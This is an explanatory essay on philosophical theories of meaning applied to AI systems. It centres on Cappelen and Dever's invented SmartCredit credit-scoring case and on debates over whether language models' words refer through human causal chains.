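# How AI systems could come to have meaningful states, and whether the concept of meaning must be extended to fit them

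## What makes a thought, a sentence or a machine state mean something

Human thoughts and sentences are about things. A belief can be about tomorrow's weather, and a sentence can describe a tower in another country. Philosophers of language and mind have long tried to explain how a brain state or a string of sounds comes to be about anything. Some of them now ask the same about neural networks, which are programs that learn a task from examples by adjusting the strengths of many connections between simple units. Cappelen and Dever (2021) set out the fullest programme for answering this question in *Making AI Intelligible*. They use theories of human meaning as a template for AI, and ask whether we must extend the notions of content and meaning to fit it.

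Their book opens with an invented case. Lucie applies to her bank for a mortgage and hands over her financial history and the passwords to her social media accounts. Within minutes the bank turns her down because her credit score is 550, which counts as very poor. No human took part in the decision; a neural network named SmartCredit computed the score. The bank can show Lucie the network, which has ten layers of 128 units, about 150,000 weighted connections, and a last layer that always outputs a number between 1 and 1,000. It can also tell her that the programmers gathered millions of old cases, each with the score a human assessor had given, ran them through the network repeatedly, and had the program adjust its weights to bring its outputs closer to the assessors' scores. With other training data, the same program could have estimated people's political affiliation or their favourite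 films instead.

Lucie asks the bank what her SmartCredit score of 550 means. The bank answers that it represents how creditworthy she is, so she asks what makes it mean that. Her third question is how the score resulted from other meaningful things that SmartCredit took into account. She points to a unit in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank replies that only the network as a whole means anything. She then asks whether the score resulted from her low income, the late card payments in her early twenties, or the fans of French film she follows on Twitter. The bank can only point to millions of operations that nobody could follow.

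Cappelen and Dever mainly ask what could make the 550 mean anything, rather than what it means. That question is a good place to start because, without an account of what gives a machine state its meaning, the bank's confident reply to Lucie only puts a label on a number, and she has no way to check it.

### Content, vehicle and metasemantics

The *content* of a thought, sentence or internal state is what it is about and how it represents that thing. Cappelen and Dever compare the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" with the left sock Alan Turing wore when he began his paper on computability. The sentence is about a tower and a city and is true only if the tower is in the city, whereas the sock is not about anything and cannot be true or false.

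The item that has a content is called the content's *vehicle*. A sentence's vehicle is ink marks or sounds, and a thought's is presumably some pattern of brain activity. In Lucie's case the vehicle is a row of digits on a screen or, if the bank is wrong about the unit in the middle, a number inside the network. Having the right vehicle is not enough for meaning. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) recalls two stock examples: an ant whose trail on a beach happens to spell "Nero played while Rome burned", and a parrot that has learned to make the sounds of the same sentence. Both produce a perfect copy of the vehicle, but doing so does not amount to using the sentence meaningfully.

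Something besides shape or sound must therefore make the difference. A semantic theory states what words or states mean, for instance that "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle. A *metasemantic* theory explains why they mean it, so Lucie's question about what makes the 550 an assessment of her is metasemantic. Cappelen and Dever add a further level, *meta-metasemantics*, which concerns why those explanatory facts, and not others, fix meaning. One such question is why a name's history, rather than the descriptions in a speaker's head, should settle what the name refers to. These questions matter in practice when somebody wants to apply a theory to a machine and has to decide which parts of it to keep, even if they can seem idle for human language.

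### Outputs, internal states and attitudes

People who ask whether an AI system "means anything" may be asking about any of three things, which Millière and Buckner (2026) treat separately in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. The first is the meaning of outputs, that is, whether the words or numbers on the screen are about things such as loans, cities or people. The second is the content of internal states, such as whether a pattern of activation (the numbers that a network's units pass along as it handles an input) represents that the subject of a sentence is plural. The third is attitudes such as belief, desire and intention.

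An attitude such as belief requires more than a state with content. A network may hold information about Lucie's income without believing anything about her, if belief requires a state that stays stable when a question is reworded and that combines with desires to produce action. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein hold roughly this view of language models. They find strong reasons to credit the models with internal representations, but think it debatable whether these are beliefs, since the answers change with the prompt. Outputs can also have meaning when whatever carries them has no mental states. The figures in a printed timetable are about trains, although the paper has no thoughts. So a proof that chatbots lack beliefs would not show that their sentences are meaningless without the further premise that words get their meaning only from the mental states of whatever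 produces them. Grindrod is among those who reject that premise.

Meaning is also distinct from consciousness, since a state can be about something without anyone feeling it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive for cover. On Ruth Millikan's theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004), the splash has the content that there is danger at that place and time, but nobody supposes that the splash has feelings. Millière and Buckner see an emerging consensus among philosophers and cognitive scientists that current language models are unlikely to be conscious. Some think consciousness depends on the workings of a living body; others note that the models lack features that leading theories require, such as feedback loops that maintain an internal state. There is no such consensus about whether the models'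 states have content. One could still hold that nothing has content unless it belongs to a conscious being, but that claim needs its own argument.

### Inside the head or outside it

When the bank looks inside SmartCredit to explain the 550, it behaves like an *internalist*, someone who thinks content depends only on what is inside the speaker or system. *Externalists* hold that content depends partly on history, surroundings or community. The best-known argument for externalism is a science-fiction thought experiment in Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973).

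In Putnam's thought experiment, Twin Earth is a planet exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and rivers, which people there call "water", is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H2O. Nobody can tell XYZ from water at normal temperatures and pressures. Putnam sets the case in 1750, before either planet had the chemistry to discover the difference. Oscar lives on Earth and has a counterpart on Twin Earth who is his exact duplicate in appearance, feelings and interior monologue. Yet Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O, while his twin's applies to XYZ. What is inside a speaker therefore does not fix what the speaker's words apply to.

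An internalist may reply that in 1750 the word applied to both liquids and that chemists later narrowed its meaning. Putnam answers that a person who points at a glass and says "this is water" intends the word to cover whatever is the same liquid as the stuff in the glass, and only investigation can reveal what that liquid is. If someone had brought a jug of XYZ to Earth in 1750, people would have called it water and been mistaken. The argument rests on this judgement, so a reader who does not share it has no reason to accept the conclusion.

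Putnam says he cannot tell an elm from a beech and that his concept of an elm is the same as his concept of a beech. His word "elm" still applies only to elms, because he relies on other people who can tell the trees apart. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. Similarly, many people buy, sell and wear gold but only a few can test it, and the word "gold" has its full meaning whoever uses it.

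Externalism still leaves a role for what is inside the thinker. In *The meaning of 'meaning'*, Putnam (1975) distinguished "narrow" psychological states, which presuppose nothing beyond the person who has them, from "wide" ones such as jealousy of a rival, which requires that the rival exist. The two Oscars share all their narrow states, and one can also attribute a shared narrow content to them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even philosophers who tie reference to the outside world can accept this. Externalism holds only that external facts help determine meaning, and Grindrod insists for this reason that one still has to look at how a language model processes words.

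### How a name reaches its bearer

Twin Earth shows that outside facts matter, but it doesn't explain how a particular word comes to refer to a particular thing. For names, most later writers start from the picture in Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity*, a set of lectures from 1970. Kripke argued against the view that a name refers to whatever fits the descriptions a speaker associates with it. Someone who knows only that Richard Feynman is a famous physicist, and can't tell him from Murray Gell-Mann, can still talk about Feynman. Or suppose a speaker believes only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, when an unknown man called Schmidt really did it. On the description view, the speaker has been talking about Schmidt all along, which Kripke finds plainly wrong.

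Kripke's alternative is a causal chain with three steps:

1. **Baptism.** Somebody gives the thing its name, by pointing at it or by describing it. Kripke's example of a description is Neptune, which the astronomer Leverrier could have named before anyone saw it, as the planet that was disturbing the orbits of certain others.
2. **Transmission.** Other people pick up the name and pass it on. Each of them, Kripke thinks, must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they heard it from. A man who hears "Napoleon" and decides that it would suit his pet aardvark does not meet this condition, although history still connects his use of the name with the emperor.
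3. **Later use.** A speaker at the far end of the chain refers to the thing at its beginning, even if most of what the speaker believes about it is false and the source of the name long forgotten.

Kripke offered this as a better picture than the old one, but denied that it was a complete theory and saw gaps in it. A causal chain may well run from "Santa Claus" back to a historical saint, yet children who use the name probably do not refer to him, so not every causal chain secures reference. The account also takes for granted the notion of intending to keep a name's reference. That is a modest assumption for human speakers, but a machine without intentions fails the condition as Kripke states it. Anyone who wants to extend the account to machines has to identify such intentions in them, replace the requirement with another, or drop it.

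### Room for error

Kripke's speakers can be wrong about Feynman because the causal chain behind his name settles whom they are talking about before they form any opinion of him. No act of naming fixes what the internal states of frogs and credit-scoring programs are about, so it is much harder to explain how those states could be wrong. An account of their meaning has to explain this, because a state that could never be wrong about flies would not represent flies and would only be an effect of whatever triggered it.

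The simplest causal theory holds that a state represents whatever causes it. Suppose that flies set off a certain neural state in a frog, and that a bee occasionally does too. Millière and Buckner explain that, on this theory, the state represents flies-or-bees rather than flies, so the frog is never wrong. Anything that might have counted as a mistake is another cause of the state, and so becomes part of its content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

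The usual solution appeals to function. The pineal gland's function is to secrete melatonin, and a damaged gland keeps that function even when it can no longer secrete any. On the most common account, an item's function is whatever selection favoured earlier items of its type for doing. In the frog's case, ancestral frogs fed well because this state occurred when flies were present and guided the tongue towards them. The state's function is therefore to signal flies, and it is in error when a bee sets it off. Such theories are called *teleosemantics*. Several of their defenders count learning as a form of selection alongside evolution, which is why the idea appeals to people who think about trained machines.

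Selection still leaves open exactly what a state represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists three candidates for the frog's state: a fly, frog food, or a small, dark, moving object. Millikan's theory gives the second answer, because food kept the frog's ancestors alive. If the third is right, the frog made no error when the bee triggered the state, since a bee is also a small, dark, moving object. Fred Dretske, another founder of the approach, found the same problem in bacteria that carry tiny magnets. The magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held near the water can lead them up to their death. Either the magnets have then misrepresented where the safe sediment lies, or they have correctly indicated the local magnetic field. Selected function makes error possible but does not by itself determine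 which cases are errors, and a network's training history may be just as ambiguous.

### How a language model is made

Lucie's network learned from cases that people had scored. The language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which most of the present debate is about, first learn from plain text. Engineers split the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In *pretraining*, the network receives sequences from a corpus that often contains trillions of words and computes the probability of each possible next token given the ones before it: P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for an enormous number of examples. Inside the network, each token becomes a list of numbers, a vector, which successive layers revise using the surrounding tokens. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", for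 example, the vector for "it" can take in information from "class". These activations are the candidate vehicles for internal content. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. In *post-training*, engineers train it further, first on sample prompts with good responses and then on responses that people have ranked for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The most advanced models also learn at this stage to write out a chain of steps before they answer. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding from pretraining that such a model only predicts tokens, since post-training optimises it for other things and a system's training objective does not fully describe what the system does.

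### Template and extension

Cappelen and Dever's programme has two halves. The template half starts from the observation that people, too, are neural networks whose insides reveal little about what their words mean. Philosophers have still explained human meaning through causal history, community, biological function and other things, and the same explanations may work for machines. The extension half starts from the differences between people and machines. Philosophers developed those theories for humans, who have a childhood, sense organs and an evolutionary past, and SmartCredit has none of these. If a theory doesn't fit a machine, the machine may have no content. Alternatively, the theory may treat the human way of having content as the only way, in which case the concept of meaning has to be broadened.

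Philosophers have since disagreed about whether AI systems' outputs and internal states mean anything, and if so, why. Some hold that language models' words refer to things because the models learned them from people whose words do, much as a speaker can use a name learned from others. Teleosemanticists hold that training can give a network's internal states meaning, as evolution did for the frog's. Others explain meaning by how a word or state relates to other words or states, or by the interpretation that makes the best sense of what a system does. Sceptics reply that the outputs mean nothing, even if readers find meaning in them. If machines do have contents, some may be impossible for humans to express, or may arise in ways that no theory of human meaning covers.

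## Cappelen and Dever's proposal: adapt theories of human meaning to machines

*Making AI Intelligible* argues that the content of AI systems needs an externalist explanation, but that existing externalist theories are too specific to humans. Because these theories can be made less specific to humans in several ways, Cappelen and Dever argue that we also need meta-metasemantics to guide the choice between the resulting versions. They call their position de-anthropocentrized externalism. Their book appeared in 2021, the year before ChatGPT, and its main example is a machine that scores people rather than a chatbot.

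### Why the weights do not explain the score

The code of some programs shows what their output means. Cappelen and Dever's example is a program that checks whether a number is prime. It might divide the number by every smaller whole number above 1 and print "yes" if there is always a remainder. A reader who knows the definition of a prime can see that these steps check it, and so can see why "yes" means that the number is prime. In SmartCredit, by contrast, no group of the 150,000 weights spells out a definition of creditworthiness. Someone with enough patience could use the weights to calculate why Lucie's records lead to 550 and not to 610, but would still not know why 550 is an assessment of anybody's credit.

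The book compares content with the value of money. Nobody can find out what makes a banknote valuable by studying the paper and ink, because its value depends on who issued it and what people will exchange for it.

The comparison with forged money supports externalism better than the difficulty of reading a network does. Better tools for looking inside networks might remove that difficulty, and an internalist could wait for them, but a perfect forgery is not genuine money even if no test of the paper can expose it. Similarly, suppose that one company trains a network to score credit, another trains one to score the risk that a driver will have an accident, and the two networks happen to end up with identical weights. An externalist will hold that a 550 from one is about credit and a 550 from the other is about driving. This is Twin Earth with networks in place of the two Oscars, and it has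 the same weakness, since anyone who thinks that identical networks must have identical contents will reject the externalist's verdict.

### Removing the human details

Taken literally, Kripke's account of names implies that SmartCredit's output refers to nothing, because the network doesn't name things or intend to use names as others do. But Kripke was writing about people, so he had no reason to separate what is essential to reference from what is particular to how people refer.

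Cappelen and Dever therefore propose *anthropocentric abstraction*, which means taking a theory of human content, finding the parts that are specific to how humans do things, and replacing each with a more general condition. What humans do should then be one way to meet the condition, and a machine may meet it in a different way.

The general condition could become vacuous. Suppose someone reduces Kripke's account to the claim that an item refers to whatever stands at the start of its causal history. Everything has a causal history, so a wool sock would refer to a sheep. A useful abstraction has to exclude cases like the sock and allow a state to be wrong about its object.

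Which details are merely human depends on how people and machines actually compare. One of the comparisons in the book is that people make AI systems deliberately, whereas nobody designed human beings. Mścisławski (2022), in *Is AI case that is explainable, intelligible or hopeless?*, a review of the book, objects that the part about human beings is a very strong ontological assumption. It is, but the adapted theories need only the part about machines, which is not in dispute. Other comparisons follow from the theories themselves:

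- People meet many things through their senses. SmartCredit meets Lucie only through records that others have compiled, though these also lead back to her.
- Both learn from examples, but a child learns a word in the course of a whole life, and SmartCredit learned from millions of cases of a single kind.
- Evolution gave human organs their functions. A network has a much shorter history, in which an algorithm changed its weights to reduce its errors.
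- Speakers rely on experts in their community and can ask them questions. SmartCredit depends on the assessors whose scores it learned from, and cannot ask them anything.
- People have intentions, including the intention to use a word as others use it. SmartCredit is a poor candidate for having any.

A theory that relies on the senses or intentions will need more changes to fit machines than one that relies on learning or causal contact.

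### What "high risk" applies to

SmartCredit's verdict amounts to the claim that Lucie is high risk. Cappelen and Dever ask what makes the verdict about Lucie, what makes it about the property of being high risk, and what makes the machine attribute that property to her rather than merely produce a pair of labels. They answer each question with a different theory.

For the property, Cappelen and Dever's proposal uses Kripke's theory of reference, which covers general terms such as "gold" as well as names. People anchor such a term by applying it to samples. Two human details are obstacles to applying the theory to SmartCredit: the act of naming, and later speakers' intention to keep the reference the same.

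Training can take the place of the act of naming. SmartCredit gives low scores because training adjusted it to fit old cases that the assessors had scored low. This history connects its low scores with risky borrowers, much as the history of "gold" connects the word with early samples of the metal. The network need not have perceived the borrowers or intended anything about them.

Mścisławski picks out three difficulties that the book itself raises: what the anchoring event is, what counts as a chain of transmission, and what it takes for an AI system to be part of one. Training consists of a vast number of tiny adjustments, none of which looks like a baptism. The bank's staff already used the expression "high risk" before anyone built SmartCredit, so one could say either that the network joined their chain and inherited their meaning or that training started a new chain.

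The choice matters when the assessors were wrong. Suppose they always marked down applicants from one district, although people there repaid their loans as well as anybody. SmartCredit would learn to do the same. If it inherited the bankers' term, its low scores for that district are false, because the term applies to people who are unlikely to repay. But if training anchored a new term to the sort of applicant the assessors marked down, the same scores may be true. Mścisławski observes that the correctness of a trained system's answers then depends on what its trainers believe. This is unwelcome for someone the bank has refused, since a prejudice in the training data would become part of what the score means.

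The intention to preserve reference also needs a substitute. In Kripke's account, a man who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to his aardvark lacks this intention, so his use of the name doesn't refer to the emperor. Similarly, a film company might buy SmartCredit's weights and train them further until the output predicts how much a customer will like a film. The causal link to the old borrowers would remain, but nobody would think the new scores were about credit. An adapted theory therefore needs a condition that the film company's network fails but SmartCredit still meets after a routine update. The condition could be that the later training uses cases of the same kind, or that people keep using the output for the same purpose. These two requirements can conflict, as when a bank keeps using the scores for the same decisions after a recession has changed which customers are risky.

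Language models learn words from people who already use them with a meaning, so the idea of joining a human chain applies more easily to these models than to SmartCredit. Other philosophers have based a view of AI meaning on this idea.

### What makes the verdict concern Lucie

Nothing in SmartCredit obviously works as a proper name. It receives figures about an applicant's income, payments and acquaintances, and it would do the same calculation for another applicant with the same figures. If there is no name, a causal chain of the kind Kripke describes has nothing to pass along.

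Cappelen and Dever turn instead to the theory of mental files, which François Recanati developed, and to earlier work by Gareth Evans. On this theory, a thinker keeps what they have learned about an individual in a mental file, which is something like a folder. The file is about that individual even if the information in it is wrong, whereas a description applies to whatever fits it. The file is about that individual because the thinker stands in a relation to them that can provide information, such as seeing them or hearing about them. Recanati calls such relations epistemically rewarding. Evans held that a name refers to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. A file full of mistakes can thus still be about Lucie if she is the main source of its information.

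Perception, attention and memory are details of the human case. Without them, there is still a route by which information passes from a person into a system, where somebody who wants to know about that person can use it. Lucie's financial history and social media accounts provide such a route, and the row of figures that SmartCredit receives can serve as the file. If two applicants have identical figures, they have separate files even though the contents are the same, because the figures came from different people.

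It is harder to tell whom the verdict is about when the information comes from more than one source. Suppose the bank's software mixes Lucie's records with those of another customer of the same name. Most of the figures come from Lucie, but the low score is mostly due to a single unpaid loan in the other customer's records. If the dominant source is the one that supplied the most information, the verdict is about Lucie and is probably false. If it is the one that most influenced the score, the verdict is about the other woman and may well be true. Evans's theory includes no way to measure dominance in a network, because the question did not arise for the gossip and testimony he had in mind.

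Cappelen and Dever accept that what an output is about also depends on the interpreter's aims. Mścisławski notes that the book's approach raises the question of whether to seek general or specific knowledge. A loan officer wants to know whether Lucie will repay, so it makes sense for the officer to take the network's verdict as being about her. A regulator who suspects discrimination may want to know how the network treats anybody with a certain profile, in which case it makes sense to take the verdict as being about a type of applicant. Cappelen and Dever see this dependence on aims as further support for externalism, since studying the network's internal workings would not reveal those aims.

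### What joins Lucie to the property

The words "Lucie" and "high risk" on a sheet of paper might be a list of topics for a meeting. They become a claim only when somebody attributes the property to the person, which philosophers call predication. Cappelen and Dever draw on Scott Soames and Peter Hanks, who hold that propositions do not represent anything by themselves and that representation begins with acts in which thinkers predicate properties of things. This seems to make it harder to explain how machines could represent anything, because it is natural to think of predication as something a conscious person does in making a judgement.

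The book still treats predication as an act, but drops the human account of what makes an act predication. According to its *teleofunctionalist hypothesis*, a mental act is an act of predication because its function is to help produce judgements that guide action. "Function" has the same historical sense here as it does for the frog's fly signal or the pineal gland. Evolution may have given human mental acts this function. In SmartCredit's case, the function could come from the training, which favoured outputs close to the assessors' scores, and from the bank, which built the system so that it could act on those outputs. The hypothesis does not mention neurons or layers, and Mścisławski counts this independence from any particular architecture as a very strong advantage.

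A causal chain or a mental file would not have done the same job, because each connects an item with something outside it. Here the system is already connected to Lucie and to the property of being high risk, and the question is what it does with them.

The hypothesis leaves open where a machine's functions come from. SmartCredit's programmers may have wanted to predict who would repay. Training rewarded agreement with the assessors, and the bank's managers may want above all to limit losses. These aims usually coincide, but they can differ, and each would give a slightly different account of what the output is for. Functions also change over time. A system could have acquired its outputs for one purpose and now produce them for another. The book's last chapter discusses systems whose goals shift as they operate, and argues that philosophers of content need to know more about the technical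 details than they usually do. Teleosemanticists have taken up the larger question of whether selection through training can determine what a network's internal states are about, and not only whether the network predicates something.

Attributing a property is also different from standing by the attribution. A witness who asserts that the car was red takes on a responsibility that someone who only imagines a red car does not. Cappelen and Dever outline how one might study assertion and commitment in people and machines together, although Cappelen is sceptical about the category of assertion. In Lucie's case, one could hold that SmartCredit attributes a property to her and the bank asserts that she has it. The claim about her would then have a definite content, and the bank, rather than the software, would have to answer for it.

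### Choosing by what we can come to know

Adapting theories of human meaning to machines requires deciding what counts as the anchor of "high risk", the dominant source of a file and the origin of a function. The original theories don't settle these questions because they were not developed for such cases. Kripke's own views can't settle the details of a machine-friendly version of his theory either, because that version is no longer his theory. Cappelen and Dever therefore turn to meta-metasemantics. If we know why causal history matters to human reference, we can look for whatever plays the same part in a machine.

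Cappelen and Dever begin with a proposal by Timothy Williamson. It revises the principle of charity, which is to interpret people so that as many of their beliefs as possible come out true. Williamson replaces truth with knowledge, so that the right interpretation is the one on which the thinker knows most. The book illustrates the difference with a thinker who has had contact with only one of two people and has formed a number of beliefs as a result. Most of these beliefs are false of that person but happen to be true of the other. Charity therefore favours the interpretation on which the beliefs are about the stranger. Knowledge maximisation does not, because someone who has had no contact with a person, direct or indirect, doesn't know things about them, however well the beliefs happen to fit.

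The proposal explains why causal contact matters to reference, which Kripke took for granted. Humans come to know about particular things through such contact. A different kind of creature might learn about things by another route, and that route could then settle what its states are about. Abstracting from the human case therefore means keeping the connection between reference and knowledge while letting the route to knowledge vary. The sock's causal link with a sheep does not make the sock refer to the sheep, because the link doesn't help anyone learn things by treating the sock as a message.

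Williamson's principle does not carry over to SmartCredit unchanged. It concerns what the thinker knows, and knowing something is usually taken to involve believing it, so the principle would apply only to machines that have beliefs. There is also a question of whose purposes count. Mścisławski explains that a person may want to know why they received a bad classification, while the system may be doing something like searching for the minimum of a mathematical function. Cappelen and Dever therefore replace the thinker's knowledge with the interpreter's. One can set the three principles side by side. For each possible interpretation *i* of a system's states or outputs:

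- charity chooses the *i* on which most of the system's beliefs are true;
- Williamson's principle chooses the *i* on which the system knows most;
- the interpreter-centred principle chooses the *i* on which people learn most from the system's outputs.

Only the last principle can apply to a network that has no beliefs. It implies that a score of 550 assesses Lucie's credit, not her height, because people who read the scores as being about credit can learn something from them.

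### Whether content then depends on our interests

Switching to the interpreter creates a problem. What people learn from an output depends partly on what they want to find out, so their interests seem to help determine what the machine means. How serious this problem is depends on where those interests have their effect.

Human interests might matter only once, when we decide which kind of theory suits machines. They would explain why we care about, for example, a network's training history. But once we had the theory, that history would determine what each output meant, whatever a particular bank or customer wanted. Money depends on people in a similar way. It would lose its value if everyone stopped accepting it, but a single shopper can't make a banknote worth more by wanting it to be. People could therefore still be wrong about what a score means, even if its meaning depended on human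 interests in this way.

The analysis of how the verdict refers to Lucie goes further than that, because the loan officer and the regulator use the same output with different aims and take it to be about different subjects. The output could be said to have two contents, or one content for each reader. Either way, Lucie would have to ask what the score means for a particular reader. Her answer might differ from the bank's, and the principle does not determine whose knowledge takes priority.

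Interests cannot make an output mean just anything, since a reading has to yield knowledge. But this requirement creates a problem, as the case of the assessors who marked down a whole district shows. One can read Lucie's low score as the information that she is unlikely to repay, or as the information that the old assessors would have marked her down. SmartCredit was trained to agree with the assessors, so the second reading will be right more often, and someone who only wanted to collect as much knowledge as possible should prefer it. On that reading, the network makes hardly any mistakes, and its bias against the district does not count as one. This resembles the disjunction problem for causal theories, in which every apparent mistake becomes part of the content.

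A defender of the principle can answer that knowledge about repayment is worth more to a bank than knowledge about the habits of its former staff. That is plausible, and it restores the natural reading of the score, but it relies on what the bank wants to know. The principle therefore needs human interests to allow for error, so those interests affect more than the choice of theory.

A sceptic may conclude that SmartCredit's content is merely derived from the people who use it, like that of a printed timetable. The book's discussion of the extended mind suggests a reply. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook or a device can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it in the right way. If AI systems become part of human minds in this sense, their contents are among our own, and it is no longer strange that our interests affect them. Mścisławski doubts that this would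 make such systems intelligible, because determining their content is different from understanding what these extensions of the mind operate on. The reply also fits SmartCredit less well than it fits a tool that someone has made part of their thinking, because Lucie never chose to rely on SmartCredit.

In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever (2024) return to the guidance that meta-metasemantics can give and ask when something would be too alien to count as a way of having content. This question bears on how far the concept of meaning can be stretched, and the philosopher Matti Eklund starts from their discussion of it to examine alien languages. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) instead start from observations of what ChatGPT does and conclude that it is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent.

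### Stop signs and altered images

All of this assumes that it is worth asking what content a machine's output has. In the book, an imaginary AI specialist called Alfred takes the opposite view and wants philosophers to go away. The last chapter develops a more careful version, on which AI outputs have no content and are only evidence. Dark clouds are evidence of rain, and people take umbrellas because of them, but nobody asks what gives the clouds their meaning. A bank could treat the 550 the same way, as a number that tends to go with unpaid loans.

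Cappelen and Dever reply by asking what makes a network a stop-sign detector. Suppose it has given the right answer for every picture in a test. Its responses match the presence of stop signs in those pictures, but they also match many other things, such as the presence of a certain arrangement of red and white. If the match with stop signs is only a coincidence, they argue, it gives us no good reason to trust the network with a new picture. So someone who uses the output as evidence needs to explain why it should continue to be evidence of stop signs in particular.

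Adversarial images show that this is a practical worry. These are pictures altered, often so slightly that a person hardly notices, to make a network misclassify them. A network that had identified a stop sign may give the altered picture a very different label. If the network's outputs have content, it has made a mistake about a stop sign, but if they are only evidence, it has made no mistake, and the engineers have found a case where a useful correlation fails.

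The second description is less natural but coherent. Engineers can say that the network has failed because it no longer serves their purpose, just as they can say that a stuck barometer has failed without thinking it had a false opinion about the weather. They can also investigate the causes of the correlation to find out whether it is likely to hold for new pictures, without asking what the output means. The examples show that a good test record alone does not justify trust, and a defender of the evidence-only view can accept that.

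Adversarial images also leave people who believe that networks have content disagreeing about what that content is. The network may have misrepresented the altered sign, or it may never have represented stop signs and had always responded to a pattern of pixels that stop signs usually produce. Dretske's bacteria, misdirected by a bar magnet, raised the same problem. An externalist of the book's kind has some reason to prefer the first answer, since the people who labelled the training pictures were labelling stop signs, and the users want to know about stop signs. Examining how the network processes the picture would not reveal that reason.

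Another argument in the book concerns *explainable AI*, the research field that tries to give people understandable reasons for what AI systems do. Cappelen and Dever point out that reasons have content. If the bank tells Lucie that SmartCredit's reason for the low score was her late card payments, the bank implies that something in the network was about those payments. Anyone who offers such explanations therefore needs a theory of content.

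This argument is stronger than the one from stop signs, but it has limits. The bank could instead tell Lucie that her score would have been 620 if she had paid on time. That would be useful to her, and engineers could check it by changing the record and running the network again. This explanation describes a cause of the score but leaves open whether the network represented late payments. Alfred can accept every explanation of this sort. But he has to give up talk of the machine's own reasons, which many people would want before they let a machine decide about loans.

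### What the reviewers made of it

Nikhil Mahant, who reviewed the book for the *Philosophical Quarterly*, identifies its essential premise as that the outputs of neural networks seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human utterances. Cappelen and Dever then ask how the outputs come to have those contents. Alfred can accept that the outputs seem to have them but deny that they do, so the premise needs support from the arguments about stop signs and reasons, which do not quite answer him. For someone who already believes the outputs have the contents they seem to have, the book's project makes sense without those arguments.

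Mahant fairly describes the results as "high-level, framework observations" about how a metasemantics for AI should proceed. Nobody could use the book's theory and SmartCredit's training records to determine what the unit with the output 13,483 means, or whether it means anything. The analyses of "Lucie is high risk" illustrate a method, and each stops at a list of choices.

Mścisławski praises the clarity of the book's case for externalism but complains that it never explains what Cappelen and Dever mean by content. More seriously, Mścisławski finds that the book does not sufficiently justify its moves from Kripke to mental files and then to functions. The book also does not indicate whether the problem with an earlier theory is permanent or might disappear with more research or better technology.

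The three theories explain different things, which partly answers the complaint. Kripke's account of "high risk" does not compete with a theory of how the verdict refers to Lucie, and a philosopher might also combine several theories to explain a human sentence. But the complaint still has force against the method as a whole. If one may alter a theory to fit a machine, and switch to another whenever the first does not fit, it is hard to see how any machine could lack content. Knowledge maximisation is the only principle in the book that could limit which machines count as having content, but a thermometer passes its test, because people learn a great deal from thermometers.

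## The view that language models borrow reference from human writers

Nobody taught SmartCredit a name, so Cappelen and Dever had to find something in its training that could take the place of an act of naming. Language models, by contrast, learn from text in which people were already using names to talk about each other, places and books. Several philosophers therefore think that Kripke's account of names fits these models with little change. They hold that when a chatbot writes "Shakespeare", the word refers to the poet because the model got it from writers who were referring to him.

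### Why ignorance does not prevent reference

Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue for this view in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024). They respond to the argument that a model takes in only strings of symbols, and that the form of a symbol does not reveal what it refers to. Their answer, as Ostertag explains in a critical reply, *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), is that these strings have natural histories that connect them with their referents. For example, the name "Shakespeare" appears in a biography because the biographer was writing about Shakespeare.

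Mandelkern and Linzen's main example is a man called Luke, who reads an article consisting of one sentence, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and repeats it to somebody. The sentence is false, because Gödel proved this, but what Luke says is still about Peano. He has never met Peano and would not recognise him, and the only thing he has read about him is wrong. Sceptics about AI point out that a model has had no experience of Peano. Using an argument of Kripke's, Mandelkern and Linzen reply that Luke has had none either and still refers to him.

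In a well-known thought experiment, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine an octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. They argue that it would not know what "coconut" means because it could not connect the word with coconuts. Koch replies in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025) that people can refer to things they could not identify.

Luke's case shows that ignorance alone does not prevent reference, but it does not show that a language model is a link in the chain as he is. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) say that Mandelkern and Linzen think this depends on whether models belong to our speech community. Internalists can reject an earlier step in the argument by denying that a word's history determines what it means. Baggio and Murphy offer an internalist reply in *On the referential capacity of language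 models*.

### The intention to keep the reference the same

Luke intends to use "Peano" for the person the article was about. Kripke thought that anyone who picks up a name must have an intention of this kind, and this requirement is the main obstacle to the view. Koch assumes that language models have no mental states, at least not in the sense that we do, and so has to explain how they could borrow a name without intending anything.

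Koch distinguishes picking up a name from using it later. People mostly use familiar names automatically, without forming any intention about the reference. To keep the reference, they only need to have not decided to use the name for something else, as the man with the aardvark did. A system without intentions cannot make that decision, so it always meets this condition.

Picking up the name requires more, because something must ensure that the newcomer's use continues the earlier use. For people, an intention ensures this, and it can be as general as intending to use the name as others do, whoever its bearer is. Koch argues that a language model's design ensures it instead, since pretraining makes the model use words as its training text does. Kripke included the intention condition to exclude people who knowingly depart from the usual reference, and building a system that cannot do so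 also excludes such cases.

The proposal also sensibly implies that when further training changes what a system's output is for, as when the film company retrained SmartCredit, the design no longer preserves the old reference. Koch accepts that today's models only happen to have continuity with human usage, and that engineers could build one that departed from it.

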